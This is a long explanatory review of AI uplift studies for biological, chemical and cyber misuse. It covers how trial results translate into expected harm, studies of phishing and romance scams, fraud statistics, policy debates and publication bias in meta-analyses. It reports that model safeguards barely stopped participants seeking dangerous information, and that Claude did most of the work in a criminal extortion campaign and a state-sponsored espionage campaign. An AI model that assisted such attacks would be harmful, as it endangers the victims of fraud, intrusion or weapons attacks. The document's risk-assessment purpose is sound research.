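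Heavier AI users were not significantly more successful at cell culture. People who were struggling may have asked the AI more questions, which could hide any benefit from using it.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Newer models, better tools or more practised users could produce more uplift. On the other hand, participants worked on separate and partly simplified tasks, so even those who succeeded did not show they could carry out a whole project alone.

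### What forecasters expected

Most forecasters had expected AI to help much more than it did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The overall median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it, but the groups differed widely.

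Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, with medians of 30% without AI and 40% with it, while the superforecasters expected 8% and 16%. The virologists' main mistake was overestimating the novices' ability, not the effect of AI. Their medians imply a risk ratio of about 1.3, which is closer to the trial's pooled estimate than the superforecasters' ratio of 2. Each group had so few people that these differences could be due to chance.

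When Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of the forecasters again, 26 had lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak caused by people, 30 had left it unchanged and 9 had raised it. The median forecast for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models was that 7% of the AI group would complete the sequence. No such repeat appears to have been published, so nobody knows whether the forecasters are now too cautious.

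### Why the computer-based results look so different

In early 2025, o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. Zhang and colleagues, at the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested whether people who use the models gain such ability.

Fifty-seven novices worked on eight sets of biology problems. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered mostly written questions, switching between AI and the internet alone with each task. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds, and each typically did one long programming task, either with or without AI.

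Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts who had used the internet without AI. Safeguards did little to stop participants, 89.6% of whom reported little difficulty in getting potentially dangerous information.

The comparison with experts makes the novices look better than they should, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The written results also depend on only ten people, a few of whom found some of the questions online. A ratio doesn't show how well anyone did, since accuracy roughly quadruples whether it rises from 5% to 21% or from 20% to 83%.

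Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between this result and Active Site's. The interval for the computer tasks starts at 2.63, just above 2.62, where the pooled interval for the laboratory tasks ends. The models can't explain the gap either, since the two studies used largely the same ones. Refusals are also unlikely to explain it, because Active Site had the companies' safety filters switched off.

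The more likely explanation is that the tasks differ. At a computer, a novice can submit the model's answer. Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so much of the measured uplift may have been the models' own performance. In a laboratory, a novice has to notice that an experiment is going wrong, describe the problem, recognise bad advice and do the work by hand. A test question also comes with the problem already stated in an expert's terms, whereas Active Site's novices had to work out what to ask.

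The control group's tools also matter. Suppose 20 of 100 novices would find workable instructions online in eight weeks, and 80 would get them from AI. If only ten have the manual skill to follow the instructions, and those ten would have found them online anyway, then ten people finish with or without AI, even though AI quadruples the number who have workable instructions.

A high score on a computer-based test is therefore weak evidence that a model would help a novice in the laboratory. Conversely, Active Site's result gives little reassurance about harms that people can cause entirely through a computer.

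### Two laboratory pilots

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure. Five had the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1, a model from late 2024. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, and one of the five without it did. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without.

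These numbers are far too small to establish an effect. If AI made no difference and four of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, chance alone would split those four between the groups at least this unevenly about half the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should concentrate on how AI helps or misleads people rather than on statistical significance. In their early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The version in the main study avoided that mistake, but gave answers so long that reading them slowed people down. Developers and safety researchers can learn from such details, but only a larger trial can show whether the uplift is big enough to worry about.

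Anthropic also ran a small laboratory pilot. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that the pilot found no evidence of uplift and that all participants did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, which left little room for AI to help.

### Amazon's study of written plans

Amazon's study, published in July 2026, was much larger but involved no laboratory work. Gupta and colleagues report results from 527 usable one-person teams, although the group sizes in the paper add up to 531. Participants wrote attack plans for invented scenarios in one of four domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. The study tested an unnamed model that Amazon had not yet released.

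One group used AI from the start, one revised its plans with AI on the second day, and one never had AI. This let the researchers separate AI's effect on writing a plan from its effect on improving one. In at least one domain, the two effects were statistically significant and went in opposite directions.

Only the radiological domain met the study's rule for material uplift, which covered both the science and the practical side of plans. In the chemical domain, AI improved the practical side of revised plans but not their science, and that gain may have come from people having a second attempt rather than from the model. The radiological finding is more secure because it also held for people who used AI from the start, whom the study compared with others making their first attempt.

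The quality of the model's instructions was a poor predictor of how much the model helped. Reviewers rated the instructions as expert-level in 69% of chemical cases and 68% of radiological ones, yet only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Good instructions add little if people can find equally good ones elsewhere, or if the instructions don't address the hardest part of the plan.

Amazon then trained the model to resist the requests that had produced the uplift, and updated its filters. According to Gupta and colleagues, the revised model no longer exceeded the study's thresholds. The radiological result therefore applies to the model before those changes, not to the version Amazon released.

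### Trained scientists and newer models

The newest results come from system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write instructions for a difficult virology procedure that other scientists had published. Graders checked each set of instructions for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

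Six biologists had only the internet, ten also had an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only group. It averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group.

That is a real improvement in the written work, but it would not have changed the result in a laboratory, because instructions fail whether they contain four fatal errors or seven. Nobody produced a complete set of instructions, and all but two participants made at least four critical errors. The comparison between models is also uncertain. In an earlier trial, biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those who later used its successor. The earlier group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, so the extra day or chance may explain the difference.

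Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. In one trial, seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three had only the internet. The model's system card describes the uplift as significant, but the control group was so small that one unusually weak chemist could account for much of it. In another trial, five three-person teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of a biological scenario, though every team's plan still had critical gaps.

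In a separate exercise, six biologists each worked with an expert in using language models to design a defence against an invented crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one. Graders estimated that the work the teams did in 16 hours would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

But every team had the model, so the exercise did not measure uplift. The graders estimated the time saved by guessing how long the work would have taken without the model. The comparison between teams gives some evidence on whether AI can replace specialist knowledge, but six teams are too few to settle that. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams did slightly better, although graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs.

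The card for Mythos 5.1 also relies on experts' ratings of how much the model helped them. The scale runs from 0, for no help beyond a simple web search, to 4, for the insight of a world-leading expert. The median rating in biology was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. In chemistry, two of three experts compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0.

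MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for basing its judgement on so few people. Three experts gave the chemistry ratings, and replacing one of them could change the overall picture. Ratings also require experts to imagine what they would have achieved without the model, a weakness shared by users' reports of feeling better after talking to a chatbot.

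As a precaution, Anthropic treats both models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that neither could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones, though it said this was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. Because the trials were small, the precaution is easier to defend than the judgement that the models couldn't replace experts.

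For cybersecurity, the June card reports what the model could do by itself, not how much it helped people. No large published trial appears to have randomly assigned would-be hackers to either AI access or a control group. Tests of the model alone are more informative here than in biology, because software can carry out many steps of a cyberattack, but they still don't show what people could have done with older tools.

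### Results and the models they cover

The table leaves out the 2024 studies and the exercises that had no control group. In every row, the control group had internet access but no AI. The Los Alamos interval is a rough calculation from the counts. A dash means a single interval would not summarise the result.

| Trial and models | Participants | Outcome | Effect of AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
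| Active Site, mid-2025 models | 153 novices | Completed the core laboratory sequence | 0.79 times | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| The same trial, pooled afterwards | 153 novices | Success at a typical laboratory task | 1.42 times | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, mid-2025 models | 57 novices | Accuracy on computer-based problems | 4.16 times | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Los Alamos, ChatGPT o1 | 10 novices | Success on the first attempt | 3 times | 0.5 to 20 |
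| Amazon, unnamed pre-release model | 527 one-person teams | Experts' ratings of written plans | Material uplift in one domain of four | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 trained biologists | Quality of written instructions | Significantly better | – |

None of these results comes from the most capable models now available. The models in Active Site's trial are more than a year old, and developers have released several generations since. Even Mythos 5.1 has a successor, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as highly capable in biology research and cybersecurity. The 2025 trial therefore doesn't show that today's models give novices little help in the laboratory. But uplift may not have grown as fast as test scores, since the trial found that the two can differ widely.

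### Reassuring, underpowered or aimed at the wrong people

People who agree on Active Site's numbers still disagree about what they mean. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the data give some confidence that AI did not have a large effect. This is a fair reading if "large" means a fivefold increase. But both intervals for the laboratory trial include a doubling, so the result is less reassuring if a doubling would be enough to matter. The trial is good evidence against the most alarming predictions about mid-2025 models, though it does little to show that they had no effect.

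Others think the trial tested the wrong people. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people with some expertise will benefit from a better model first, because they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. On this view, experts will have had uplift for years by the time a trial finds it among novices. The post notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and that a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States.

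A commenter replied that novices are far more numerous. If one person in a million wants to kill millions of people, the United States has about 300 such people, but its 200,000 biologists with doctorates include only 0.2 on average. By these figures, malicious biologists would pose as much danger overall as malicious novices only if each were 1,500 times as likely to succeed. The ratio could be that high, because a novice who cannot finish the work has almost no chance of success. But the calculation leaves out the many people between these groups, such as those with a biology degree and a few years of laboratory work.

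The evidence on who gains most is mixed. In OpenAI's 2024 study, biologists appeared to gain more than students, though neither gain was statistically significant. According to the card for Mythos 5, the model was more useful to people with more scientific expertise. Yet several experts who tested Mythos Preview concluded that it helped most in the subjects they knew least about. One cautioned that this impression might arise because people miss a model's mistakes outside their own field.

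Another dispute concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn by doing or from a teacher. If lacking it is a strong barrier, an AI that only supplies information will not help a novice much. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive.

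That attack took place in 2011, long before modern chatbots, so it shows that a determined amateur can acquire such skills, but not that AI makes this easier. Active Site's results partly support Brent and McKelvey. More than half of the novices without AI succeeded at cell culture, which experts had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. But few novices in either group completed the whole sequence, so most of them still lacked the skill, the time or both.

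A laboratory trial of people with some training would address both disputes, but no one appears to have published one. The forum post suggests giving each participant two tasks of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without, in random order. Each person would then serve as their own comparison, so differences in experience between participants would matter less. It would be hard to find two tasks that are equally difficult but different enough that doing the first doesn't teach people how to do the second.

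## From a trial result to expected harm in the world

Even a perfect laboratory trial would measure only how AI changes the success rate of people who attempt a harmful task. To estimate the resulting harm, we also need to know how many people would try and how much damage each success would do.

### The factors a trial leaves out

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected harm from one type of attack as

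*expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

The harm AI adds is the difference between this figure with AI and without it. In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into company networks, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000, for a total of $1 million. AI then raises the attempts to 1,500, the success rate to 3% and the cost per success to $60,000, for a total of $2.7 million. A trial would measure only the rise from 2% to 3%, and scaling up the old total by that alone would give a prediction of $1.5 million.

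The number of attempts may rise because people who expected to fail now think they have a chance, or because existing criminals can work faster. It could also fall, because someone who would have carried out a simple attack might instead spend months with a chatbot on an ambitious one that they never launch. Trials can't detect these changes, because the researchers tell every participant to try. Trials also stop at a harmless milestone, so they don't show whether AI would help a thief find the most valuable files or the richest victims.

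In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine types of cyberattack, separating the number of attackers from how often each one attacks. The AI of the time increased the expected harm in seven of the nine models, and no single factor explained most of the increase across the models. They based their estimates on judgement and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. For one of the models, they consulted nine cybersecurity experts, who disagreed much more about the factors that trials leave out (the numbers of attackers and attempts, and the amount of damage) than about the chances of success.

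### Multiplying uplift along a chain

Most serious attacks have several steps, and all of them have to work. Suppose a hypothetical task has five independent steps and AI multiplies the success rate at each by 1.42, Active Site's pooled estimate for a typical laboratory task. The overall success rate then rises by 1.42⁵, or about 5.8 times. At the lower end of the estimate's 95% interval, 0.74, it falls to about 22% of its former level. At the upper end, 2.62, it rises about 120 times, a range so wide that the estimate is almost useless for predicting success across all five steps.

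Even the figure of 5.8 depends on assumptions that may be wrong. The table applies the multiplier of 1.42 to four invented cases.

| Case | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent steps, each with 50% success | 3.1% | 18% | 5.8 |
| The same five steps, but anyone who can do one can do all | 50% | 71% | 1.42 |
| Five independent steps, each with 80% success | 33% | 100% | 3.1 |
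| Four steps with 50% success and one with 1% that AI doesn't help with | 0.06% | 0.25% | 4.1 |

Whether the steps are independent matters because people differ in skill. In the second case, half of the people can complete every step and the other half can complete none. Each step has a 50% success rate, as in the first case, but AI multiplies overall success by only 1.42 because the same people pass every step.

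Anterola and colleagues point out that multiplying the probabilities of the steps doesn't require the steps to be independent if each probability is the chance of completing a step *among people who completed the earlier ones*. But a trial that gives everyone each task separately doesn't measure those chances. With AI's help, less able people might also complete the first step and then fail at the second.

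The third case shows the effect of capping success rates at 100%. A success rate of 80% can't be multiplied by 1.42, because the result would be about 114%. For the same reason, the upper estimate of 2.62 can't apply to any step that more than about 38% of people complete without AI.

In the last case, overall success cannot exceed 1% unless something makes the hardest step easier, even though the ratio looks alarming. If that step is obtaining a material, better instructions for the other four steps will not help anyone obtain it. But a model that solves only the hardest step could greatly increase the risk, and a trial that supplied the material would not detect that increase.

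The formula is different when attackers have a choice of routes. If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting into a network by deceptive email and an independent 20% chance of getting in through a software flaw, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%. If AI doubles the first chance to 60%, the total rises to 68%, about one and a half times what it was.

Anterola and colleagues used this kind of model to illustrate a threshold for cyber risk, choosing many of its values themselves. They judged the evidence on biological risk too thin to support any number.

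### What the absence of attacks shows

People often reply to such calculations that the predicted attacks haven't happened. If each of *n* independent trials has a probability *p* of producing an event, the probability of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none is roughly

*95% upper bound = 3 / n*

By statisticians' "rule of three", the rate of an event is probably below 0.3% if it never occurs in 1,000 trials, but could still be almost 30% if it never occurs in ten.

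Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before it broke apart on the tenth. By the exact formula, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%. The tenth launch was also on an unusually cold morning, so the earlier flights had not tested the same conditions.

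Both problems apply to AI. No publicly known biological attack with mass casualties has involved AI in the four years since ChatGPT's release. If we count years, the upper bound is three attacks every four years, which is too high to be reassuring. If we count attempts instead, nobody knows *n*. Five serious attempts that all failed would be compatible with a success rate of up to 45%. The models of 2022 were also much weaker than today's, so the early years provide little evidence about the current risk.

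The years without such an attack are evidence against the most extreme forecasts. If AI caused one a year on average, the chance of seeing none in four years would be less than 2%.

Smaller incidents could provide more data, but only if they resemble the feared event. According to *Threat Modeling*, a list of reports from the research organisation GovAI, a catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid would have to cause about 10,000 times as much disruption as any on record. The recorded attacks are therefore a poor guide to how likely a catastrophic one is.

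### Phishing experiments

Fraud and computer intrusion happen often enough for researchers to count cases, so they offer the best chance of checking whether AI adds harm. Researchers have mostly studied phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get the recipient to click a link or reveal a password.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, tested personalised emails on 101 people in four groups. The click rate was 12% for a control email, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails that a person had helped with. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rates for expert and fully automated emails could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction, even though they were equal in the trial. The difference from the control email is too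 large to be plausibly due to chance.

AI could help even a criminal who can already write like an expert, because it lowers the cost of each email, while the experiment compared only success per email. Suppose a personalised email costs $10 by hand and five cents with AI. A fraudster with $1,000 can then send 20,000 emails instead of 100 and, at the same 54% click rate, get 10,800 clicks instead of 54. The uplift in success per email is zero, but the number of victims could rise 200-fold if spam filters let the emails through and the fraudster could handle that many replies.

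In a larger field experiment, Czybik and colleagues sent phishing emails to about 7,700 people. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from one of the institutes involved, reports that personalisation raised click rates by a factor of 2.4 at almost no cost, although it also describes the emails as three times as effective as generic ones. This is good evidence that cheap personalisation works outside the laboratory, but it gives an estimate of the harm AI adds only if the criminals using it would otherwise have sent generic emails.

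Clicks are also a proxy for harm, though a closer one than survey answers. The survey *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), for example, asked people what they would do with AI-written emails and kept those answers separate from field behaviour. After a click, a thief still has to obtain the password, get past any second security check, move the money and launder it. If laundering is the bottleneck, doubling the clicks may not double the thefts.

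Romance scams require weeks of conversation, which makes them expensive to run by hand. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers, and many were victims of trafficking. In one division of about 300 staff, 87% did the repetitive work of finding targets and building trust, and managers then took over to extract money. The interviews showed that the gangs were already using language models widely.

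The team then told 22 volunteers they would spend a week messaging two people, one of whom was actually an AI model. The volunteers trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human. This is direct evidence that AI can outperform a person at building trust, but the sample is tiny, and complying with a researcher's request is much less serious than handing over savings. Neither the interviews nor the experiment shows how many additional people lost money.

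### Losses, forums and misuse reports

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) put reported losses from internet crime at more than $20 billion, up from $16.6 billion in 2024. The bureau also counted crimes involving AI for the first time. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* gives the total as over 22,000 complaints and $893 million in losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of those losses, about 7% of the $8.6 billion the FBI recorded for all investment scams.

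ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes these as complaints that "reported AI-related information". The $893 million therefore measures losses in cases where someone noticed AI. It could overstate the harm AI added, because a scammer who used a fake video might have succeeded with a stolen photograph. It could also understate that harm, because a victim who received a fluent message may not know that a model wrote it. The FBI said the figure might be too low.

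Many victims never report their losses. *'What a fool I was'* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) gives a record $15.9 billion for reported scams, alongside estimates of more than $500 billion a year. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) also estimates about $500 billion, for cybercrime worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That total includes spending on defence and recovery from attacks, as well as stolen money.

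A single assumption can change that estimate a lot. To estimate losses by individuals, Lukosiute and colleagues scaled up a US survey of six types of crime, assuming that these made up 30% of cybercrime against individuals. Their report also gives a share of 14% for 2024, which would raise the estimate for individuals from about $200 billion to about $440 billion.

On Lukosiute and colleagues' central estimate, a 20% increase in cybercrime caused by AI would add $100 billion in harm a year, a level that some AI companies have treated as catastrophic. An increase of 0.2% would add $1 billion. They conclude that existing data are too poor to reveal such changes. A survey repeated in the same way each year might still detect a large increase even if its totals were always wrong, because its errors would largely cancel out when years were compared. But it couldn't establish that AI caused the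 increase.

Criminals' discussions give a better idea of where AI helps. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, examined a collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages. They found that AI had mostly spread in areas that were already heavily automated, such as social media bots, manipulation of search results and some romance scams. It had done little to help beginners, who found ready-made scripts more useful. The models' safeguards also seemed to have some effect.

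Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, found a similar pattern on Dread, a forum on the dark web. Of 373,024 posts and comments about fraud between 2018 and January 2026, 1,102 mentioned AI, most of them in a hacking community. The communities for attacking banks and laundering money produced eight mentions, compared with about 52 expected at the average rate. This fits the idea that AI has made preparation easier without removing the bottleneck at the end.

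But forum posts are a weak measure of criminals' use of AI. A launderer who uses a chatbot every day may never mention it on a forum, and a beginner may talk about AI without ever committing a crime. The data also end before the release of today's models, which can carry out far more of an intrusion by themselves.

AI companies can see directly how their models are used. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That November it attributed an espionage campaign against about 30 targets to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Lukosiute and colleagues quote the report's account of Claude searching stolen data for valuable information, which suggests that AI could increase the damage from each successful attack as well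 as the number of attempts.

These reports are strong evidence that AI was used and did work people would otherwise have had to do, but much weaker evidence that it caused additional harm. A state-sponsored group has skilled staff and other tools, and might have broken into the same organisations without AI, only more slowly. To estimate what AI added, investigators would have to compare how many targets the group breached per month before and after it adopted Claude. The reports also cover only misuse that a company detected on its own service.

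### What defenders gain

Defenders also use AI. Banks and email providers use it to block suspicious payments and messages, and Heiding and colleagues tested language models on detecting phishing emails as well as writing them. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them. That estimate compares the number of uses, but the losses from one successful scam can exceed the savings from a hundred correct warnings.

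In the basic model, better defences mainly lower an attack's chance of success. Suppose AI increases attempted frauds by 50%, while AI filters cut the success rate by 40%. Expected harm then falls by 10%, since 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. For a small firm that faces the same increase without a filter, expected harm rises by 50%. Lukosiute and colleagues warn of this unevenness because wealthy countries and large companies account for most security spending.

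Some defences also fail against particular crimes. Three popular safety filters flagged none of Gressel and colleagues' romance-scam conversations, probably because each message looked like ordinary friendliness.

Fraud also harms the people whom gangs traffic into scam compounds to carry it out. If language models replace these workers, gangs may traffic fewer people, even if they steal just as much. Lukosiute and colleagues note that gangs could instead traffic more people if AI makes each coerced worker more profitable.

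### Linking uplift to later crime

Researchers could test whether uplift trials predict crime by studying many types of crime at once. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest choosing a representative set of attacks, tracking signs of AI use in each, and asking a standing panel of experts whether the combined uplift has crossed a threshold. Adding uplift trials to their plan would allow a direct test.

A team could choose ten types of fraud and intrusion, including some that AI probably helps little, such as stealing cards from letterboxes. Twice a year, it would run trials on harmless versions of each and measure how many attempts people complete per hour and per dollar, as well as how many succeed. It would publish its predictions, then survey the same large panel of households and firms about their losses over the following year. Bank records could check the answers. The team would estimate

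*change in log losses = common trend + b × log of measured uplift + error*

If *b* is close to 1, losses rise in proportion to uplift. If *b* is close to 0, the trials don't predict harm. If *b* is 0.5, a doubling of measured uplift would correspond to a 41% rise in losses.

With only ten types of crime, the correlation would have to be above about 0.63 to reach statistical significance, so the team should cover several countries. Differences between languages would also help, because foreign fraudsters could already write passable English, but AI may have improved their Finnish or Japanese far more. If losses rose most for the crimes and languages where the trials had found the largest uplift, it would be hard to attribute the pattern to a general increase in online shopping.

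Criminals may still move from one crime to another, and new banking rules could affect some frauds more than others. The team would need to record such changes and check whether the types of crime had followed similar trends before AI became widely available.

A bank could run a simpler experiment to test a defense, by giving an AI scam warning to a random half of its customers. About 1% of Americans lose money to bank or card fraud in a year, according to the survey that Lukosiute and colleagues used. Detecting a 10% reduction in that rate would take about 148,000 customers per group, and a large bank has many times that number.

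### Acting before the evidence exists

Such a study would take years, and governments have to decide in the meantime. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, argue that policy should rest on scientific evidence and also help to produce it. They see expert disagreement about a risk as a reason for governments to speed up research. In a 2024 article, many of the same researchers argued that policies that are hard to reverse should have to meet a high standard of evidence, because a government acting on speculation may burden useful products while missing the real danger.

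Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies disclose their failures selectively, and researchers study the harms that are easiest to measure. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies demanded more research for decades to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry ties that it didn't disclose. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations.

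Those ties are a reason to read the argument carefully, but they don't refute it. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect. By the mid-1960s, large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. Nobody has yet done equivalent research on most harms from AI, so a demand for more evidence is less suspicious here than it was for tobacco.

Casper and colleagues are more persuasive when they distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. They accept that uncertainty can justify postponing a ban, but it can't justify postponing a duty to report incidents, allow outside risk assessments or protect whistleblowers, since these are how a government would find out whether a ban is needed. They list 15 such measures and argue that the burden is light because large developers have already promised much of this. Smaller companies might find it heavier. Bommasani and colleagues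 also want policy to generate evidence, so they have little reason to oppose most of the list.

They still disagree about costly restrictions, but a restriction can be worth adopting without proof that it will work. Suppose a rule would cost $20 million and has a 10% chance of preventing $500 million in fraud. Its expected benefit is $50 million, so it is worth adopting even though a 10% chance is not proof. Waiting for stronger evidence makes more sense when a government can correct its mistake easily, as with many kinds of fraud, than when a developer is about to release model weights that nobody can recall.

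The same arithmetic can justify almost any restriction if its supporters assume a large enough disaster. Governments can limit this by publishing the probability and damage they assumed, and by setting a date when the restriction ends unless new evidence supports it. Reporting duties would help supply that evidence. If developers had to publish how many accounts they banned for fraud, broken down by type of crime and language, researchers could compare those figures with victims' losses.

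## Combining studies when meta-analyses disagree

Governments that wait for better evidence will mostly get more studies, which then have to be combined. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. It can help answer questions that no single study can, but it doesn't always settle them. Researchers have published at least six meta-analyses of violent video games since 2010 and still disagree about whether the games make players more aggressive.

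### How missing studies create an effect

A meta-analysis can include only the results that researchers can find. Publication bias distorts the published record because some results are more likely to be published than others. In psychology, journals have tended to favour statistically significant results, and researchers often leave the rest unpublished.

Imagine that violent games have no effect on aggression and that many teams run experiments with 50 people per group. The measured difference, d, then varies around zero with a standard error of about 0.2. A positive result counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 × 0.2, or about 0.39, and roughly one experiment in 40 gets that far by luck. If journals publish only those, then

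*average published d = 2.34 × 0.2 ≈ 0.47*

where 2.34 is the average of all values above 1.96 on a standard bell curve. A meta-analysis of 20 such papers would report a clear effect, while another 780 experiments sat in file drawers.

It is hard to believe that anyone ran 780 unpublished experiments, but flexible scoring can produce the same result with far fewer. If researchers can score the noise blasts in enough ways to give each experiment a one-in-five chance of a significant positive result, they need only 100 experiments to get enough such results for 20 papers.

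If violent games raised aggression by d = 0.2, about one experiment in six would reach significance, and the published ones would average d = 0.50. The published average would be nearly the same if the games had no effect, so someone who saw only the papers could barely tell whether there was one.

In medicine, researchers have measured the bias directly. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared published antidepressant trials with the records that drug companies had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made the results look positive. The drugs' effect appeared about a third larger in the journals than in the agency's files.

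### Correcting for studies that nobody can see

Without such files, researchers have to infer the missing studies from the published ones. Many start with a funnel plot, which shows each study's effect against its precision. Large studies should cluster near the true effect and small ones scatter widely on both sides, so the points form a funnel. If small studies with weak or negative results are missing, one side of the funnel looks empty.

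**Trim-and-fill** is meant to restore the symmetry. It removes the most extreme small studies, recalculates the centre, then puts the studies back and adds invented mirror images of them on the empty side. The method assumes the missing studies are those with the lowest effects. Lakens, Hilgard and Staaks (2016), in *On the reproducibility of meta-analyses*, warn that it may correct too little when journals select by p-value and the true effects vary between studies.

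**PET-PEESE** draws a line through the funnel and extends it to a study so large that it has no chance error:

*published effect = intercept + slope × standard error*

The intercept is the corrected estimate. That version is called PET, and PEESE uses the square of the standard error instead. The table shows the estimate each method would give if journals published only the significant positive results from equal numbers of experiments with 50 and 200 people per group.

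| True effect (d) | Published average, 50 per group | Published average, 200 per group | PET estimate | PEESE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

Analysts usually run PET first, since it is right when there is no effect. If the intercept is significantly above zero, they switch to PEESE, which is right when there is an effect. With a true effect of 0.2 and few studies, an intercept of 0.06 would probably not be significant, so they would stay with PET and miss most of the effect. Both methods also give wrong estimates if small studies really do have larger effects, for example because of closer supervision of the participants.

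P-curve uses only the significant results. If there is no effect, their p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so a fifth fall below 0.01. With a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations and 50 people per group, about a third do. Among 20 published experiments with significant results, that means about seven instead of four, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The method assumes that researchers did not keep trying analyses until p fell below 0.05. If they did, many p-values will lie just under the threshold, which can hide a real effect.

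**Selection models** adjust the average effect for the chance that each kind of result gets published. For example, if 20 published experiments have significant results averaging 0.5 and another 40 have non-significant results averaging 0.1, the plain average is 0.23. If journals were half as likely to publish a non-significant result as a significant one, each of those 40 should count twice, and the average falls to 0.18. If they were a fifth as likely, it falls to 0.14. Some selection models estimate these chances from the data, which takes many studies, and others require the analyst to assume them.

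Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Bayesian meta-analysis*, point out that no correction consistently beats the others in simulations, so researchers can pick whichever one gives the answer they want. Their alternative fits many models at once and gives more weight to those that predict the data better. Bartoš, Shanks and colleagues, in *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects*, applied this method to a large set of psychology meta-analyses. More than 60% notably overstated the evidence for an effect, and more than half overstated its size.

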